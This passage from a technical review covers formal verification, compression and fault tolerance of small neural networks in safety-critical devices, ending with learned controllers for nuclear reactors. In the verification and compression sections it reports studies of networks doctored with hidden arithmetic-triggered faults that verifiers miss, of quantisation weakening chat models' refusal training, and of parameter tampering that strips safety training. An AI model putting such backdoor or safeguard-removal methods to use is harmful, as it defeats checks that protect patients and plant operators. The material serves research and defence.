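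The annual competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 benchmarks in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 24. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, or 94%. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but some types were much harder than others:

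| Task of the networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Choose turns for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generate images of a car at a given distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
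| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters is evidently only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The image generators are far larger than the ACAS Xu networks but have just five inputs, and the best verifiers settled all but one of their problems. The photograph classifiers have thousands of inputs and were harder, partly because the benchmark's designers had already removed the easiest problems. Each property of these classifiers also covers only one photograph and very slight changes to its pixels, while an ACAS Xu property can cover a large range of flight situations.

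Judging by parameter count alone, many embedded networks are easily small enough to verify. The motor-control network described earlier has 1,400 parameters, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network. Brain-signal decoders may be harder to verify than their size suggests. A decoder that reads 100 channels over 20 time intervals has 2,000 inputs, so its input size is closer to a photograph classifier's than to a collision-avoidance network's.

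Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for provable robustness, but they may have to give up accuracy. In one of the competition's examples, a network trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 in pixel brightness classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any change up to that size. For the same type of network trained to tolerate changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An implant maker would have to decide whether a better guarantee is worth more misread signals.

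Verifiers are software and can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They therefore include 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with known answers, as well as networks in which they have hidden counterexamples.

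The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although a team at Stony Brook University created it in two months using an AI coding tool. A regulator would probably still want more than a good competition result. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a better safeguard, in which the verifier writes out its proof and a much simpler program checks each step. One verifier, Marabou, already does this, and Ladner and colleagues name this kind of proof checking as a long-term goal for the competition.

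### Controllers in a closed loop

A proof about one output doesn't establish what a controller will do to a plant over a thousand steps. A valve position that is safe now may leave the tank in a state from which no later action can prevent an overflow. The proof therefore has to include a model of the plant. If $s$ is the plant's state, $\pi$ the controller and $g$ the model, each step is

$$s_{t+1} = g\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big)$$

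One approach is to find a set $S$ of states with two properties: every state in $S$ is within the safety limits, and every step that starts in $S$ also ends in $S$. A plant that starts in $S$ then never leaves it. In the competition's *cersyve* benchmark, a trained network describes the boundary of $S$, and the verifier checks both properties over the entire bounded range of states. Three verifiers settled all 12 problems, proving six of these safety certificates and refuting six.

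Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns stability. It uses a controller for a simplified quadrotor, trained together with a *Lyapunov function*, whose value behaves rather like energy. If the value falls at every step, the quadrotor must settle towards its target. The combined network has only 275 parameters and six inputs.

To keep the mathematics simple, the designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to an approximation of a mathematical model, and a real quadrotor with a bent propeller might behave differently. For a pump or a reactor, engineers could allow for some of this uncertainty by proving the property for a range of friction values or flow rates. Doing the same for a brain implant is much harder because nobody has a comparably reliable model of a patient's brain.

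Cordeiro and colleagues also list tools that work directly with differential equations, which describe continuous motion. These tools have their own annual competition, ARCH-COMP. They all still depend on someone supplying equations that match the plant.

### From the verified model to the device

Even a correct proof may not apply to the network that the device runs, because most verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, while computers round. Rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

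Szász and colleagues hid faults in a network that recognises handwritten digits by adding units that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and switch the network to wrong answers under chosen conditions. In one test on a graphics processor, a doctored network got 98.11% of digits right when it handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when it handled them one by one. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested missed at least two of the five faults. One fault appeared in none of the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have caught it because it was possible in principle.

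These networks were built to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters in ordinary ones. He used a check based on the network's *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads every other class by a margin $m$, no input within a distance $\varepsilon$ can change the result as long as

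$$m > L\varepsilon$$

Murray tested an existing, formally verified program that performs this check in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained image networks, he found no false guarantees for test images at the usual values of $\varepsilon$ (0.141 to 0.3). He could produce them only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. With 16-bit arithmetic, they appeared at distances of up to 0.009, so coarser number formats leave a smaller safety margin.

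Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the larger intermediate numbers made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and he found that at least 24 of those guarantees were false. In a similarly altered photograph classifier, at least 370 guarantees were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

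Murray adds an allowance for rounding to the check, making it roughly $m > L\varepsilon + D$, where $D$ is an upper bound on how far rounding can shift the result anywhere within the distance $\varepsilon$. The new check rejected every guarantee he had shown to be false and still takes only milliseconds per image. He proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the Python program that applies it is not verified.

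Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation becomes sound again if the device always does the same operations in the same order and the verifier reproduces that order and the device's rounding exactly. A microcontroller that runs one fixed program is far easier to set up this way than a graphics processor. Many embedded networks also use whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.

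The proof must cover the quantised network, because rounding the parameters can change its decisions. Alsmann and colleagues show that verification remains NP-complete with a fixed number format, even though the network then has only finitely many possible inputs. An earlier result had suggested that the problem was harder still (PSPACE-hard), but they attribute this to a richer language for writing properties, which can refer to individual bits, rather than to quantisation. In practice, quantised networks often need different verifiers from the ones that do well in the competition.

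Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, propose adjusting the precision while the network runs. Their method computes the leading digits of each number first and continues only if the decision is still unclear. For a ReLU, the sign of the sum is enough to decide whether the unit is active. In one image network, 99.6% of the comparisons in the convolution layers needed only the first block of digits. The method currently runs slowly in software, and they are still designing the hardware for it. They also warn that radiation or an attacker can flip a stored bit, after which the device no longer runs the verified network.

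Other errors arise when developers convert a network from one format to another. If a setting for how the network treats the edges of an image is wrong, for example, a valid proof can be about the wrong network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that uses the same definition of the network for training, running and verification. The system is written in Lean, another proof-checking language, and checks results from outside verifiers before accepting them. The proof does not cover the fast routines for graphics processors, and the system labels them accordingly. An implant maker would still have to show that the code on its chip matches the definition.

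### Writing the property

None of these methods can supply the property to be proved. Engineers at a power station can often write one. The competition includes networks that predict how to share electricity generation across a grid, and their properties come from physics. The power flowing into each junction must match the power flowing out, and no line may carry more than its limit. An ACAS Xu property is similarly clear, because everyone agrees on what "directly ahead and approaching" means.

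The requirement that a network treat the patient correctly has no such formula. An engineer can specify that a brain stimulator never exceeds a certain current, but a network that never stimulates also meets that requirement. One of the controllers that Nguyen and colleagues tested almost never stimulated, and a verifier could have proved that it obeyed a current limit. Proof is least useful for the properties that are easiest to specify. A simple circuit, for example, can enforce a current limit without any proof about the network.

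More ambitious properties are possible. An engineer could require stimulation to increase whenever a diseased brain rhythm stays above a threshold. That would rule out the passive controller, but it assumes that the rhythm reliably tracks the patient's symptoms, and only clinical evidence can establish that. A verifier could also compare a compressed network $f_s$ with its larger original $f_l$:

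$$\forall x \in X:\; |f_s(x) - f_l(x)| \le \delta$$

A proof comparing a compressed network with its original could show whether compression has caused the kind of breakdown seen in some of Nguyen and colleagues' distilled controllers. It would not detect faults copied from the original. Cordeiro and colleagues complained in 2025 that the standard format for writing properties could refer to only one network at a time, but the version that the competition introduced in 2026 allows several.

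The set $X$ is also hard to choose. Ideally it would contain every input that the device will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that usually nobody can define that set precisely. Researchers often settle for small regions around the training examples. If an electrode moves and the signal changes, new inputs may fall outside these regions, where the proof does not apply. Making $X$ very large avoids this problem but includes impossible inputs, and the network may fail on those even though such failures don't matter in practice.

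The property also has to describe the whole device. In Darvishi's motion-sensor example, the network receives only numbers that conventional software has computed from the raw readings. A proof about the network is of little use if the software miscalculates them. Engineers therefore need separate arguments that the processing before and after the network is correct, and that the verified network makes the complete system safe.

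### What this means for small language models

Even language models that are small by commercial standards are very large for verification tools. The competition's two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. A billion-parameter language model is about 13,000 times larger. Because transformers are difficult to verify, the designers of these two made them shallow and narrow and simplified one of the standard operations.

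Some kinds of proof are possible even for large models. Murray notes that recent work has applied Lipschitz-based checks to models with billions of parameters. But those checks establish only that a small numerical change to the input doesn't change the classification. In a sentence, adding a word such as "not" may be a small change that reverses the correct answer.

The competition's one language benchmark, *safeNLP*, shows how narrow the current proofs are. Its designers used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, reduced each list to 30 numbers, and trained a network with about 4,000 parameters to sort the lists into two classes. One version detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with typing errors or different wording and drew a box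 around the resulting points. The verifier tries to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording could fall outside the box.

The designers suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger model. A plant operator could similarly restrict a language model's output to a short list of commands and verify the controller that carries them out. Verification could prove that no command on the list takes the plant outside its limits, but not that the model had chosen the right command, because nobody has a mathematical definition of good advice.

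## Laboratory experiments on compressed models and faulty hardware

Compressing a tested model produces a different model, and repeating every test on it costs time and money. A developer may instead check that the average score has barely changed and then rely on the evidence for the original. Researchers have tried this shortcut on image classifiers, network monitors and chatbots. It works in some cases, but developers can't tell which ones from the average score.

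### What compression forgets

In an early test, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They also quantised unpruned networks. For each class, they checked whether accuracy had changed more or less than overall accuracy.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
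|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.5% | 119 |

The statistical threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the result at 30% pruning is weak evidence of a real effect. The results at 70% and 90% pruning are far beyond chance. Some flagged classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains.

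Pruning mostly changed the answers on images that were already hard to classify. Unpruned networks classified about 40% of these correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage from pruning was therefore on images with no clear right answer.

Uneven losses matter in a safety system because emergencies are rare. Suppose a pump monitor classifies 100,000 readings, and 100 of them precede a bearing failure. If compression makes the monitor miss 50 more of those 100, its accuracy falls by 0.05 percentage points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would approve the compressed version.

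*How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in chest X-ray networks. They could lose up to 60% of their parameters before overall performance dropped, but performance fell most on the rarest diseases. The experiment used only one pruning method, which deletes the parameters closest to zero.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four pruning methods on chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. It used networks with 8 million and 25.6 million parameters and removed up to 95% of their connections. The most common X-ray label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With every method, it generally took less pruning to lower the detection score by a fifth for rarer conditions than for common ones.

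The best method in the team's comparison was SNIP, which keeps the connections that most affect the training error. SNIP had an advantage, though, because the team retrained the networks after using it but not after deleting the smallest parameters. They suspect that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise common diseases, and that pruning seldom removes all of these ways. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

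Developers can recover some accuracy on rare cases by giving up some elsewhere, but someone has to decide how much loss on common cases is acceptable. *TAP-Path* (2026) describes a compressed model that identifies cancers from tissue images. Adjusting its final layer to favour rare cancers raised average accuracy on them from 67.4% to 69.7% in validation tests. In the final test, accuracy on rare cancers was 68.6%, while overall accuracy fell to 87.1%.

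### A cause that engineers can remove

A careless pruning recipe caused most of the uneven damage in one small network. *Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studied an intrusion detector, which flags attacks in the traffic between connected devices. The detector has 29,730 parameters, well within the range of an embedded network, and sorts traffic into 34 types, one of them harmless.

Biswas removed 80% of the connections in every layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell by 16 points. Macro-F1, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights all traffic types equally, halved from 0.542 to 0.271. Performance fell sharply on half of the 34 types.

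The first layer has only 192 connections, and pruning left it with 38. Nearly half of its 64 filters no longer received any input. After retraining, the network also had wrong values for a few stored averages that it uses to rescale signals between layers. When Biswas left the first layer unpruned, the macro-F1 loss fell from 0.271 to 0.013. Recomputing the averages on unlabelled data instead, without changing any connections, reduced it to 0.039. Removing most of the first layer's connections in a different type of network reproduced the collapse, which is good evidence that losing these connections was the cause.

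The damaged detector mistook one type of attack for another, but it did not let more attacks pass as harmless traffic. It also doubled the false-alert rate, which was already 29% before pruning. Operators who see that many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

### Quantisation and safety training

Compressing a chat model can also affect its *safety training*, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A control-room model might similarly be trained to refuse to help an operator bypass an alarm. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed two chat models with seven billion parameters each, Llama-2 and Gemma, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests.

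One method, AWQ, rounds a finished model's weights without retraining it. In a test that varied how each output word was selected, the original Llama-2 complied with 25.1% of the requests and the 4-bit version with 42.4%. For Gemma, the rate rose from 10.4% to 17.9%. The team also compares the 42.4% with a rate of 0.3% for the original Llama-2, but the 0.3% comes from an easier test, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the effect of rounding.

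The other three methods include some retraining. Even with harmless training examples, they raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to between 16.9% and 42.3% at 4 bits. The rates were nearly as high at 8 bits, between 15.1% and 41.7%, even though rounding loses very little at that precision, so most of the damage probably came from the retraining.

Chen and colleagues' repair method uses the original model's answers as good examples and the compressed model's answers as bad ones to adjust the parameters that matter most for safety. This took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor and reduced the 4-bit Llama-2's rate to 1.8%, but the 2-bit rate was still 12.4%. The team says the repair targets only the most essential parameters, although its standard setting selects 60% of the parameters. Adjusting only 20% left the 4-bit rate at 13.9%.

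Other experiments found that 4-bit quantisation can be nearly harmless. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) asked five language specialists to rate how a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and quantised versions of it answered 1,067 risky questions. The specialists judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit version made with the QUIK method. For a 2-bit version made with the QUIP# method, they judged 13.5% of the answers unsafe and a further 6.3% gibberish or repetition.

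The doubling at 2 bits may be due more to the method than to the number of bits. An automatic judge, which agreed with the specialists 92% of the time, rated 84.4% of QUIP#'s answers safe at 4 bits and 84.3% at 2 bits. The effect also depended on the model. QUIK left Llama's safety score essentially unchanged but lowered Mistral-7B's by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Llama's by 3.6 points and Mistral's by 1.7.

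A compressed model can keep its writing quality but refuse fewer requests than the original. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which are similar 4-bit methods. Formats with 4 to 8 bits from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points, according to the automatic judge.

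*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why the results vary so much. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies, prompt by prompt. At 8 bits, the judged outcome changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out, so one changed answer is poor evidence that quantisation has damaged a model.

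At 4 bits, one model complied with harmful requests more often, another did so less often, and the third showed no clear change. When Kaya wrote the opening words of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels suggested a larger increase of 19 points, with a confidence interval of 6 to 33 points. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of disguised harmful requests, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

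Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. Individual random versions moved the results by up to several points, but on average they had almost no effect. Reversing the real errors moved the results in the opposite direction. Real errors at half their original size still reduced Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, even though a standard measure of language ability barely changed.

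The change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. Two files made from the same model can have the same number of bits per parameter but different safety behaviour. A developer who wants to reuse the original's safety evidence has to run the same prompts through the original and the exact file that will run on the device, and compare the results.

### The midwives' assistant

One project did test the configuration it planned to deploy. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, where many nurses lack midwifery training to international standards and internet access is unreliable. The assistant runs entirely on an Android device. A small search model finds the three most relevant passages in 87 clinical guideline documents, and a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B writes an answer that cites them.

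Ren compared two language models of the same size. One gave more helpful answers, but some of its advice would have harmed someone if a nurse had followed it as written. Ren chose the other, which was about twice as faithful to its sources. At first it avoided about a third of questions by telling the user to see a doctor. New instructions stated that the user was a clinician and required specific first steps before any referral. These reduced the share of avoided questions to about 3%, with almost no increase in unsafe answers.

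Quantisation hardly affected the quality of the answers, but model size had a large effect. On one medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters running on a server scored roughly five times as high as the small model. The search found the right guidelines nearly as well as cloud systems did, but giving the small model the retrieved passages did not improve its answers on average.

On the device's graphics processor, the model's output deteriorated once the text it was handling exceeded roughly 5,000 tokens, so Ren limited it to 4,096. Ren ran most of the evaluation on a computer cluster, but repeated part of it on a real device and found results at least as good.

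An automatic judge graded the answers. It agreed with physicians on 84% of the criteria they considered met but only 68% of those they considered unmet, so it missed about a third of the failings the physicians found. A planned field test did not take place, and nobody yet knows how nurses would use the assistant with real patients.

### How one flipped bit changes an output

Even thorough tests of a model are reliable only if the device stores the model correctly. Radiation or a worn memory cell can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and a corrupted parameter stays wrong until the device reloads it from a good copy.

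The two-unit network from the hand-worked proof shows what can happen. Its output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, which never exceeds 2, and the safe limit is 2.5. Suppose the device stores the multiplier on $h_1$, which is 1, as a 4-bit whole number with a step of 0.25. The stored number is 4, or 0100 in binary. For the input (1, 1), $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 0, so the output is twice the multiplier:

| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Multiplier | Output |
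|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0100 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest | 0101 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Second | 0110 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Third | 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest (the sign) | 1100 | −1 | −2 |

One of the four possible flips breaks a limit that the verifier had proved for the intact network. A circuit that caps the current would prevent the output of 3 but not the output of 0, which leaves the patient without treatment. None of the flips has any effect when the input leaves the first unit inactive, so the fault can stay hidden until an input activates that unit.

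The number format limits how much a bit flip can change a parameter. In a common 16-bit format that stores an exponent separately, flipping the exponent's highest bit turns 0.2 into about 13,100. A 4-bit whole number can take only sixteen values, so quantisation helps here. But each block of quantised parameters shares a step size, usually stored with more bits, and an error in that number rescales the whole block. Pruning, not faulty memory, damaged Biswas's detector, but that case also shows how much can depend on a few stored values.

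### Fault injection and radiation tests

In *fault injection*, engineers flip bits on purpose and record what happens to the output. In a small network, they can test every single-bit fault. A network with 20,000 parameters of 8 bits each has 160,000 stored bits. Testing every flip on 1,000 inputs takes about three trillion multiplications, or roughly an hour on an ordinary computer. A billion-parameter language model at 4 bits per parameter has four billion stored bits, so engineers could realistically test only a sample.

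Fault injection measures what share of bit flips are dangerous, but not how often flips occur. To estimate how often they occur, engineers can run the chip in a beam of neutrons or other particles, which delivers years of natural exposure in hours. The beam also hits parts that a simulation of faults in the model's parameters leaves out, such as the processor's registers and program memory.

The two results multiply. As an illustration, suppose the beam test implies 1,000 flips per billion hours for every million bits, and fault injection finds that 1% of flips are dangerous. The 20,000-parameter network would then suffer

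$$0.16 \times 1{,}000 \times 10^{-9} \times 0.01 = 1.6 \times 10^{-9}$$

dangerous flips an hour, or one in about 71,000 years. That rate is within the SIL 4 band, but it covers only corrupted parameters. If the same network makes one decision a second and gets one in a million wrong, it makes about 32 mistakes a year with perfectly sound memory. For a network like this, training and testing deserve far more attention than radiation.

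Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) found in simulation that changing a tiny share of a chat model's parameters could remove much of its safety training with little effect on its general test scores.

### What protection costs

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra check bits from which the device can locate and reverse a flip. To correct any single flip among $k$ data bits, it needs $r$ check bits such that

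$$2^r \ge k + r + 1$$

because the check bits must distinguish every possible position of the error, plus the case with no error. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, and an eighth lets the device detect two flips at once. That adds 12.5% to the memory, or 2.5 kilobytes for the 20,000-parameter network. With the illustrative rates above, ten thousand implants would suffer about 140 flips in their stored networks over ten years, and this memory would correct nearly all of them. It cannot correct a fault in the processor's arithmetic.

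*Triple redundancy* protects against those faults too. Three units do the same calculation and the device accepts the majority answer. If each unit fails independently with probability $p$, the vote fails with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

so units that each fail one time in 100 give a system that fails about one time in 3,400.

A plant can easily power three controllers, but powering three in an implant would greatly shorten its battery life. In Nguyen and colleagues' power budget, running three copies of the brain-stimulation network would raise the total from 0.57 to 1.61 milliwatts, and the battery would last just over four months instead of a year. Running the network three times in a row on one chip would use less power than three chips, but if a stored parameter were corrupted, all three runs would use it and produce the same wrong answer.

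That is an example of *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent units. Even a small share of such faults removes much of the benefit of voting. If 5% of each unit's failures affect all three at once, the system in the example fails about one time in 1,300.

Running three copies of a network doesn't protect against mistakes in the model itself, because all three make the same error on the same signal. Using three different networks might help, but they could still fail on the same inputs. In experiments by Hooker and colleagues, the images that pruned networks got wrong were also unusually hard for the unpruned ones.

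### Between a test score and a controlled process

Most of these experiments score each output separately. When an image classifier mislabels an X-ray, the error doesn't affect the next X-ray it receives. In a closed loop, however, a wrong output changes the next input, which can make the error more or less serious than a test score suggests.

Suppose compression makes a water-tank controller let in one litre a minute too much. Its output might differ from the original's by only 1%, so it would do very well in a comparison of outputs. If the controller doesn't respond to the water level, the excess will fill 500 litres of spare capacity in just over eight hours. If it does respond, the water may settle at a slightly higher level without causing a problem.

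Chat tests cover even less of what a plant would need. A model that refuses every harmful request may still misread a pressure unit or recommend the wrong pump. Ren's evaluation comes closer because it tests whether advice would harm a patient, but a nurse still decides whether to follow that advice. Biswas's detector raises alarms but does not control valves.

The distilled stimulation controllers that Nguyen and colleagues tested did run in a closed loop, though only with a simulated rat brain circuit.

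## Simulations and reactor experiments with learned controllers

Engineers usually test a closed-loop controller on a simulated plant before connecting it to a real one. Several groups have trained networks to control simulated nuclear reactors, and in July 2026 researchers let a learned model adjust the power of a real reactor.

### How a reactor changes power

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. If each fission leads to exactly one more on average, power stays constant. This average is the *multiplication factor*, $k$. A standard set of equations describes how the number of neutrons $n$ changes:

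$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{\rho - \beta}{\Lambda}\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \lambda_i C_i$$

Here $\rho = (k-1)/k$ is the *reactivity*, $\Lambda$ is the very short time between one generation of neutrons and the next, and $\beta$ is the share of neutrons that appear late. The sum represents those late neutrons, which come from six groups of decaying fragments.

The late neutrons make a reactor controllable. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) gives $\beta$ as about 0.75% for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University, with average delays between a third of a second and 75 seconds. While $\rho$ is below $\beta$, the chain reaction can grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrive. Above $\beta$, it can grow without them, and power multiplies far too quickly for any motor to respond. A controller raising the power therefore has to keep $k$ less than 1% above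 one.

Microreactors, which produce up to about 20 megawatts of heat, often use rotating drums to control their power. One side of each drum absorbs neutrons, so turning that side towards the core lowers the power and turning it away raises it. In *load-following*, the controller turns the drums so that output rises and falls with electricity demand.

The usual controller for such a task is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. If $e$ is the difference between the desired and measured power, the controller's command is

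$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer has only three constants to choose and check. A network trained by reinforcement learning replaces them with thousands of parameters, so it has to control the reactor noticeably better to be worth the trouble.

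### One network or eight

The University of Michigan's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* describes a 2025 simulation of load-following in the Holos-Quad, a microreactor design with eight control drums. It compares a PID controller with two learned ones. One learned controller was a single network that observed the core and moved all eight drums. The other used eight networks that each moved one drum and shared information about the whole core. Because the core is symmetrical, experience with one drum helps train the networks for the others. The eight networks trained at least twice as fast as the single one and followed the demand only slightly less accurately.

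With perfect sensors, the learned controllers did about as well as the PID controller or better. Their advantage was clearer when the team added errors to the sensor readings or made conditions in the reactor fluctuate. The university reports lower tracking errors at "up to 150% lower control costs", where cost means the effort used to move the drums. Effort can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that the PID controller used up to 150% more effort than the network. The comparison also depends on how carefully the team tuned the PID controller.

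Besides PID, another alternative to a learned controller is *model-predictive control*, which uses equations for the plant to simulate several possible actions, carries out the best one and repeats the calculation. Majdi Radaideh, the study's senior author, says the repeated calculations often make this method hard to run in real time. But *GURU* (2026) describes a 100-kilowatt microreactor prototype whose designers ran hundreds of detailed simulations at different drum angles and fitted smooth curves to the results. The resulting simplified physics model is fast enough for predictive control, and an engineer can inspect its equations.

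Training a controller for a narrow task can be quick. In *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training took about an hour and each decision took about 0.025 seconds, but the controller chose drum positions for a steady reactor and did not have to manage a change in power.

### An accurate network that failed in the loop

Starting a reactor is harder to model than load-following because conditions change quickly. In *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture*, El-Genk and Schriener (2026) trained networks at the University of New Mexico to start up a simulated sodium-cooled microreactor. The networks' inputs were the reactor's power, the temperature of the sodium leaving the core and the sodium's flow rate. Their output was a position for two groups of control rods, which absorb neutrons when inserted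 into the core.

The team's first networks learned from recorded start-ups and predicted the correct rod positions very accurately on test data. When they controlled the simulated reactor, one of them levelled off at 6.37 megawatts instead of 10. Others reached 10 megawatts but withdrew the rods too fast. A small error in rod position changed the power, which changed the temperature and flow. The network's next inputs were then unlike anything in its training data, which contained no examples of recovering from the network's own errors.

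The second set of networks trained by reinforcement learning while connected to the simulator, so their training included the effects of their own actions. One of these settled at 10.02 megawatts. Another, trained only to reach 10 megawatts, ended 2.8% too high when the target was 7.5 megawatts and 2.5% too high when it was 5. The team added no noise to the sensor readings, so the test conditions were unusually good.

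The training also rewarded each network for copying a start-up run by a conventional controller. The results can therefore show only that a network can learn to do nearly the same thing as the conventional method, not that it controls this reactor better.

Each network had three hidden layers, and only those with 64 or 256 units per layer completed the start-up; those with 16 or 32 never did. The 13 successful controllers came from six of 25 training runs, five of which were for troubleshooting. By a simple count, a network with 64 units per layer has about 8,700 parameters and one with 32 has about 2,300, so either would fit on a microcontroller. The smaller networks may have failed because they were harder to train rather than because they could not represent a good controller, so distillation from a larger network might still work.

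A conventional program limited the rods to 0.125 millimetres per second, whatever position the network commanded. At that speed a rod takes 80 seconds to move one centimetre, which gives other systems time to respond to a bad command. Reactivity in this design also falls as the reactor heats up, so the reactor can follow changes in demand to some extent without any rod movement.

### The PUR-1 experiment

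Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor in real time* (2026) reports the test on a real reactor. The laboratory worked with Purdue and the University of Illinois to connect its own high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The team first used an automatic control loop to adjust the reactor's power remotely. It then added a reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics.

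The system calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod to correct small fluctuations in power, and sent the commands to Indiana. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. PUR-1's own safety system could override the experiment throughout.

The auxiliary rod is probably the one Theos and colleagues describe. It consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, which a motor moves up and down in the reactor pool. Moving it changes the reactivity only slightly. In their design, data from the reactor's control system pass through a *data diode*, which lets information travel in only one direction. Commands can reach the auxiliary rod's separate controller but not the three main control rods. If the July experiment used this equipment, the hardware limited what the learned model could do even before the safety system had to act.

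PUR-1, a low-power reactor for teaching and research, is a forgiving place for a first test. Natural circulation of the pool water is enough to cool it. In one five-hour experiment at varying power, the water near the surface warmed by only about 1 °C. A commercial reactor produces far more heat, which changes the reactivity and makes the reactor harder to control.

The experiment showed that a learned model can help control a real reactor while a conventional safety system retains final authority. It did not test a small model on a local device, because the computing took place hundreds of miles away. The announcement doesn't include the size of the adjustments, how long the system ran or whether the learned model held the power steadier than the ordinary control loop. Holding a steady power is also much easier than starting up, following demand or responding to a broken pump.

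### From the simulator to the reactor

Theos and colleagues also tested the accuracy of their *digital twin*, a set of models that runs alongside PUR-1 and receives its data. Over two complete cycles of raising and lowering the power, its predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. The team attributes this mainly to errors in the curves that relate rod position to reactivity, along with small errors that passed from one model to the next.

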